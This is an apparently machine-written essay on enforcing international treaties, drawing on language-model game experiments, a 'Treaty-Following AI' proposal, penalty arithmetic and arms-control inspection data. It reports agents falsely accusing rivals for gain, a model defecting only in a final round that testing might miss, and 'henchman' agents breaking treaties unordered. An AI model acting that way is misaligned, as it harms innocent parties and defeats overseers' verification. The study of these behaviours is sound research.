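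The GovSim lake could be adapted to test this with language models. Each fisher would represent a state that can sign a catch quota, refuse it or withdraw from it in any month. Members would see one another's catches and could pay to impose tariffs on a violator. Researchers could then vary the size of the tariff and measure how many states stay in the treaty and how many fish are left after both members and non-members have taken their catch.

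## What the results imply for enforcing treaties

These games can support two conclusions about treaties. One is a prediction that if a sanction makes models comply, it should make governments comply too. The other is about the models themselves. If governments let agents negotiate, monitor or carry out agreements, an agent's behaviour in a game is a sample of the behaviour the treaty has to govern.

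Findings from these games can help us decide what to let a model do, even when we learn little from them about how states behave. If a model falsely reports a competitor, for example, we have a good reason not to let it file a foreign ministry's complaints.

### Models as stand-ins for states

Results from these games can support predictions about states only if the game's incentives match those of a treaty, the models follow the game well enough to respond to those incentives, and their responses resemble those of states.

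Most of the games don't reproduce the incentives of a real treaty, because a program collects the fines and nobody can quit. Researchers could design better games, but a realistic setting alone doesn't make the incentives realistic. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, two companies race to develop AI. A company advances 1 step in a round if it develops safely and 1.5 steps if it doesn't. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in the lead at the end wins 100 points. The winner then risks a setback that wipes out its score, and the risk grows with its share of unsafe rounds. A company that develops unsafely and loses faces no setback, whereas a treaty penalty should apply to any violator that inspectors catch.

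The game also gives large rewards for small violations. If both companies play safe for nine rounds, they tie and end with 59 points each. If one of them instead plays unsafe once, it wins the whole prize. Even in the riskiest version, its chance of a setback is only 10%, compared with 90% for a winner that always played unsafe, so it can expect about 99 points. To see that opportunity, a player has to track who is ahead and what a lead is worth.

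The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model, a series of questions to find out whether it could do this:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Work out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

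A model like Qwen2.5-7B can quote a penalty clause without being able to tell whether breaking the rule would benefit it. Newer models would probably do much better. In the game with a lying king, for example, o4-mini recognised every false announcement in a separate test. But the audit covered only Qwen2.5-7B, and few studies check comprehension, so a reader often can't tell whether a model rejected an incentive or failed to notice it.

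The same study compared newer models with 340 people who had played the two-company race. It also measured how much a player's next move could be predicted from facts such as the rival's previous move, the gap between the companies and the level of risk. The last column shows how much of the prediction rested on the rival's previous move:

| Players | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's previous move |
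|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |

GPT-5.4-nano plays unsafe almost exactly as often as people do on average, but its moves are barely related to its rival's. Claude Sonnet 5 plays unsafe far less often than people but seems to react to a rival much as they do. Sanctions work by provoking a reaction, so Sonnet might be the better guide to their effect. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between group averages and individual behaviour in other social dilemmas.

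People also varied more than the models did. The researchers sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven, while nearly all the games by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two, both starting with mutual safety. A treaty has to withstand its least cooperative member, so a simulation that leaves out the less common kinds of player will make enforcement look easier than it is.

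Treaty simulations usually tell each model which party it represents, and this can outweigh the incentives. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, had small open-weight models play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. In scenarios where pollution gave each player the best individual payoff, the group almost never settled on it when the prompts described the roles' motives, even if they also included a full table of payoffs. With the table but without those descriptions, the Qwen models reached the polluting equilibrium 65% to 90% of the time. A sanction only changes the payoffs, so a simulation with strong role descriptions could wrongly suggest that the sanction has no effect.

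Other details of the setup can matter just as much. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, simulated talks in which five agents had up to 15 turns to agree on a regulation before an authority decided for them. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, and turning on the models' reasoning made no difference. When agents kept structured notes on concessions and open issues, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. A ready-made summary of the talks didn't help. By comparison, US agencies that negotiate a rule with the affected parties reach full consensus about a third of the time. Someone using these simulations to forecast treaty talks would predict near-certain failure or likely success, depending on whether the agents took notes.

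One objection is that holding out may have been sensible, since the parties lost nothing by waiting for the authority. Andric answers that simple scripted negotiators who conceded as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. This shows that agreement was possible, but not that any party would have been better off agreeing, because the scenarios have no numerical payoffs. The effect of the notes is harder to dismiss, because the deadline rule was the same with and without them.

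Even a model that behaved exactly like a person would not behave like a state, whose decisions pass through ministries, legislatures and allies. Researchers who have models play states generally accept this. Chupilkin does not claim that models mirror states, and Adl and Williams interpret their results as patterns in the training data about how leaders are expected to behave.

Despite these objections, the games can still help negotiators find loopholes in a draft treaty. If agents find a way to exploit the draft, such as reporting innocent rivals, the loophole is real whether or not states behave like models, and negotiators can close it before a government finds it. They shouldn't use the games to estimate how many states will comply.

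### Models acting for treaty parties

To apply these results to agents that work for a treaty party, we have to assume that governments will give agents decisions that a treaty covers, and that the agents will behave in that work as they did in the games. The agents don't need to resemble states.

Governments may be slow to delegate this much authority to agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal proposal for binding governments' agents to treaties, describes existing agents as too brittle for the purpose. But an agent can affect compliance before it has that authority, for example by advising an official to accuse a rival. The official may reject the advice, so the games are better evidence of what an agent will recommend than of what its government will do.

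Another fair objection is that many prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff, but this may be the most relevant condition because a ministry's agent would presumably have orders to serve its own side. With such a goal, the models in Sajja and colleagues' catering contracts often breached first. Those results apply only to particular models and prompts, so a treaty body would need to test the agents that governments use.

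*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look for provisions that its plan might breach, consider the plausible interpretations and refuse if the risk of a breach was too high. The aim is to prevent "henchmen", the paper's term for agents that are loyal to their government but willing to break the law for it. A henchman might violate a treaty without orders because it judged that this would help its government. The government could then deny responsibility, and a government that had acted in good faith would struggle to prove that it had.

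Under the proposal, the agents' compliance doesn't depend on fear of sanctions, even sanctions against their own state. An agent that complied only out of fear would be a henchman, since it would break the treaty whenever breaking it was advantageous. The simulated town supports this reasoning, because sanctions there didn't stop the agent Anchor, whose instructions favoured conflict. Penalties should therefore target the government that chooses and instructs the agents. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that international law should treat the agents' actions as the state's own.

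The proposal depends on agents reliably putting the treaty above their orders. Changes to the prompt made the catering agents' breaches much rarer but didn't end them. Even at the lowest rate, 3%, the chance of at least one breach in 100 independent agreements is 95%. Training might constrain agents more firmly than a prompt does, but it can also weaken a constraint. Ye and Steinhardt found that agents fine-tuned on unrelated bad advice made false accusations.

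To comply with a treaty, an agent also has to get the facts right. *Treaty-Following AI* cites, as evidence of legal skill, AI-written submissions to a 2025 international law competition, which received average to superior scores. But in the audit of the AI race, the model that could recall the rules often lost track of the current state of the game. Whether a catch of 10 tons is legal may depend on how many fish are left, so an agent that cites the right article could still break the treaty if it gets that number wrong.

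The proposal also warns that several agents could break a treaty together while each stays within the law. Suppose a treaty limits a country to 50 tons of fish, and six of its agents each plan to catch 10 tons. Each catch looks legal on its own, but the total is 60 tons. The country could prevent this by dividing its quota among the agents in advance or by keeping a shared record that they must check before fishing.

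Verification may be the hardest part of enforcement. One suggestion is that governments stress-test each other's agents until they are satisfied with the agents' interpretations. But such tests could miss an agent that defects only in the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Governments could also check that nobody has altered an approved model, or have the agents connect regularly to a certified server that audits their decisions. Those checks would catch a government that swapped its agent, but an approved model could still have a flaw that testing missed.

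### When the innocent pay

Whether agents or officials make the decisions, enforcement will sometimes punish a party that has complied. Suppose that cheating gains g, that inspectors catch a cheat with probability p, and that they wrongly punish a complier with probability q. A penalty of F then costs a cheat pF on average and a complier qF. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

(p − q)F ≥ g

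Suppose cheating gains a member 10 a round, and inspectors catch cheats with probability 0.4 and wrongly punish compliers with probability 0.05. To deter cheating, the penalty must be at least 10/0.35, or about 28.6. At that penalty, a complier loses an average of about 1.4 a round to false sanctions. If compliers gain less than that from the treaty, they are better off outside it.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of punishing a complier | Smallest penalty that deters | Average cost to a complier |
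|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 28.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 16.7 | 3.3 |

At the smallest penalty that deters, the cost to a complier is

qF = g / (p/q − 1)

For a given temptation g, an honest party's expected loss from wrongful punishment depends only on how many times more likely a cheat is to be punished than a complier. An inspectorate that doubles detection but quadruples false alarms can deter cheating with a smaller penalty (16.7 instead of 28.6), but honest parties lose more on average (3.3 instead of 1.4).

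The treaty can reduce this burden by paying each fine to the other members. If all members comply and face the same risk of being fined, each gets back on average what it loses. But members then profit from accusing one another, and that incentive produced false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing game. Tariffs and other trade sanctions don't compensate members in the same way, because much of the harm they do brings no gain to anyone.

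Whoever sets the penalties may not bear the harm from false accusations. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that audits applicants and sometimes flags honest ones. If the firm doesn't bear that harm, it chooses severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts the harm audits more and punishes less. A powerful state that doesn't expect to be accused might similarly prefer a treaty with harsh penalties and little inspection.

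### Why countries stay outside

States can stay out of a treaty even if its inspectors never make a mistake. Barrett (1994) finds in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that agreements without an outside enforcer can achieve little.

Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. If three countries cut, each gains 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop too, and the country that left loses its gain of 2. A treaty with three members is therefore self-enforcing. With four members, each gains 6, but a member that leaves gets 12, because the remaining three still benefit from cutting. The treaty will therefore stay at three members even if there are 100 countries, which would each gain 390 if all took part.

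All 100 countries can sustain a treaty if each cut is worth only 0.101 to each country, because a single departure then makes cutting unprofitable for the rest. But each country gains just 0.1 from full cooperation, so the treaty is hardly worth having.

Members can also penalise outsiders, and *The theory of international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 2005) discusses trade restrictions as a way to enforce agreements. In the example, a country gains 6 by leaving any treaty with four or more members, so a tariff that lowers an outsider's payoff by more than 6 would keep everyone in. The members still have to impose the tariff, and each may prefer to leave that to others. The language-model experiments on costly punishment are relevant to whether members would impose it, but they provide little evidence about whether a state would join the treaty.

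Outside enforcement may also crowd out the parties' own enforcement. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite evidence that coercive sanctions can do this in private contracts. Huang and colleagues found that enforcement added little for models without a stated goal, which is compatible with crowding out but doesn't show it.

The October 2026 climate study, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, does let agents decide what to commit to. Its agents, which are not language models, negotiate over how much to reduce methane, on a scale from 0 to 1, and pay a penalty in any year in which they do less than they promised. These are the ranges from three runs at each penalty level:

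| Penalty | Commitments broken | Average effort promised | Group's total reward | Peak warming since 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54 to 1.56 °C |
| Low | 5 to 15 of 69 | 0.11 to 0.68 | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C |
| Medium | None | 0.19 to 0.83 | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47 °C |
| High | None | 0 to 0.32 | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47 to 1.48 °C |

A medium penalty ended the violations, and a high one made agents promise less. The evidence that strong enforcement also discourages participation is weak, because the number of agreements each agent accepted varied widely under both penalties, from 3 to 138 with the medium one and from 0 to 117 with the high one. Peak warming barely differed between the two penalties, so agents facing the high one seem to have cut emissions about as much despite promising less.

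The learning process may explain some of the agents' caution. Agents in training try actions partly at random, so they sometimes break promises by accident. If each accident brings a large penalty, they may learn not to promise much. A government might be cautious about making promises for a similar reason if a recession or a change of leadership could stop it from keeping them.

### What arms control treaties do

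A lot of effort in real treaties goes into detection. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Its three main findings are about who inspects and how, not about the size of penalties.

In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4% of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. These inspectors were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as cameras that run continuously.

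The data show what states agreed to, but not whether it worked. States may choose institutional inspectors because a treaty has many members, or because its subject is easy enough for them to accept independent inspection. In a separate analysis of 31 agreements, the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) assumes that inspectors' access, their independence and automatic inspections affect deterrence. This is plausible, but testing it would require evidence on actual violations.

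Andersson Sundén and colleagues also note a weakness seen in the games. States can often demand a special inspection of a suspected violator, but they have not done so when the suspect had a powerful ally. They therefore suggest that an AI treaty should let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. They concede that AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, the technology changes within months, and qualified inspectors could earn several times as much in industry.

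### Lessons for treaty design

The best-supported lesson is that enforcement should not depend on members choosing to accuse each other. In the games, agents falsely accused competitors when they could gain from it and often left real crimes unreported when reporting took effort. States are similarly reluctant to accuse a well-connected violator, although the setting is very different. Regular monitoring by an independent body avoids both problems, provided that it produces few false alarms. Where members still file reports, it can help to track each accuser's accuracy and impose escalating reputation penalties for false reports, although the evidence for these measures comes from one study with simulated competitors.

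Expiry dates are also a concern, because several models defected as a known end approached. But changing a treaty's length doesn't solve the problem by itself. Battaglini and Harstad show in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* how a long agreement can attract members. A country that invests in green technology weakens its position in the next negotiation, because others can then ask it for deeper cuts. A long agreement delays that negotiation. In their model, only large coalitions commit to a long agreement, so each country has a reason to join and help make the coalition large.

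A long agreement can also outlast the conditions that made it enforceable. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in frontier AI development by two rival countries. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so if the trailing country secretly resumed work, it would catch up faster the later it started. It would take 12 months at the beginning of the pause, but 5.7 months after two years. The other country would have less time to respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring as the pause goes on. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs, but the reason enforceability declines is sound.

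A treaty could have a long term, with reviews well before the end at which members strengthen monitoring or renew the treaty. It could also hold deposits until after the final date, so that a member that commits a last-minute violation can still lose its deposit. Support for these remedies is weak because they follow from the theory and none of the experiments tested them.

The evidence for restitution is strong in a simulated fishery but much weaker for treaties. Under a treaty, a state must hand over what it took, or a custodian must already hold something of equal value. Restitution also requires something that can be returned. Fish in a holding tank can be, and emission permits might be, but a country that has secretly trained a more capable AI model can delete the model and still keep what its researchers learned.

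The evidence moderately favours funding enforcement with money collected from all members in advance. The argument from second-order free riding is clear, and institutional inspectors are common in multilateral treaties. The experiments with managers give less support, because communication often explained much of the gain in cooperation. A shared budget for inspectors also covers only detection, so if members must then impose a tariff at their own expense, each can still leave it to the others.

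A common fund could cover that cost too. If imposing the tariff costs a member 2 units in lost trade, the fund could pay 2 units to each member that proves it imposed the tariff. No member would then save anything by refusing. Members would have to contribute before any violation occurs, because once they know who the violator is, its allies and main trading partners have a reason not to pay.
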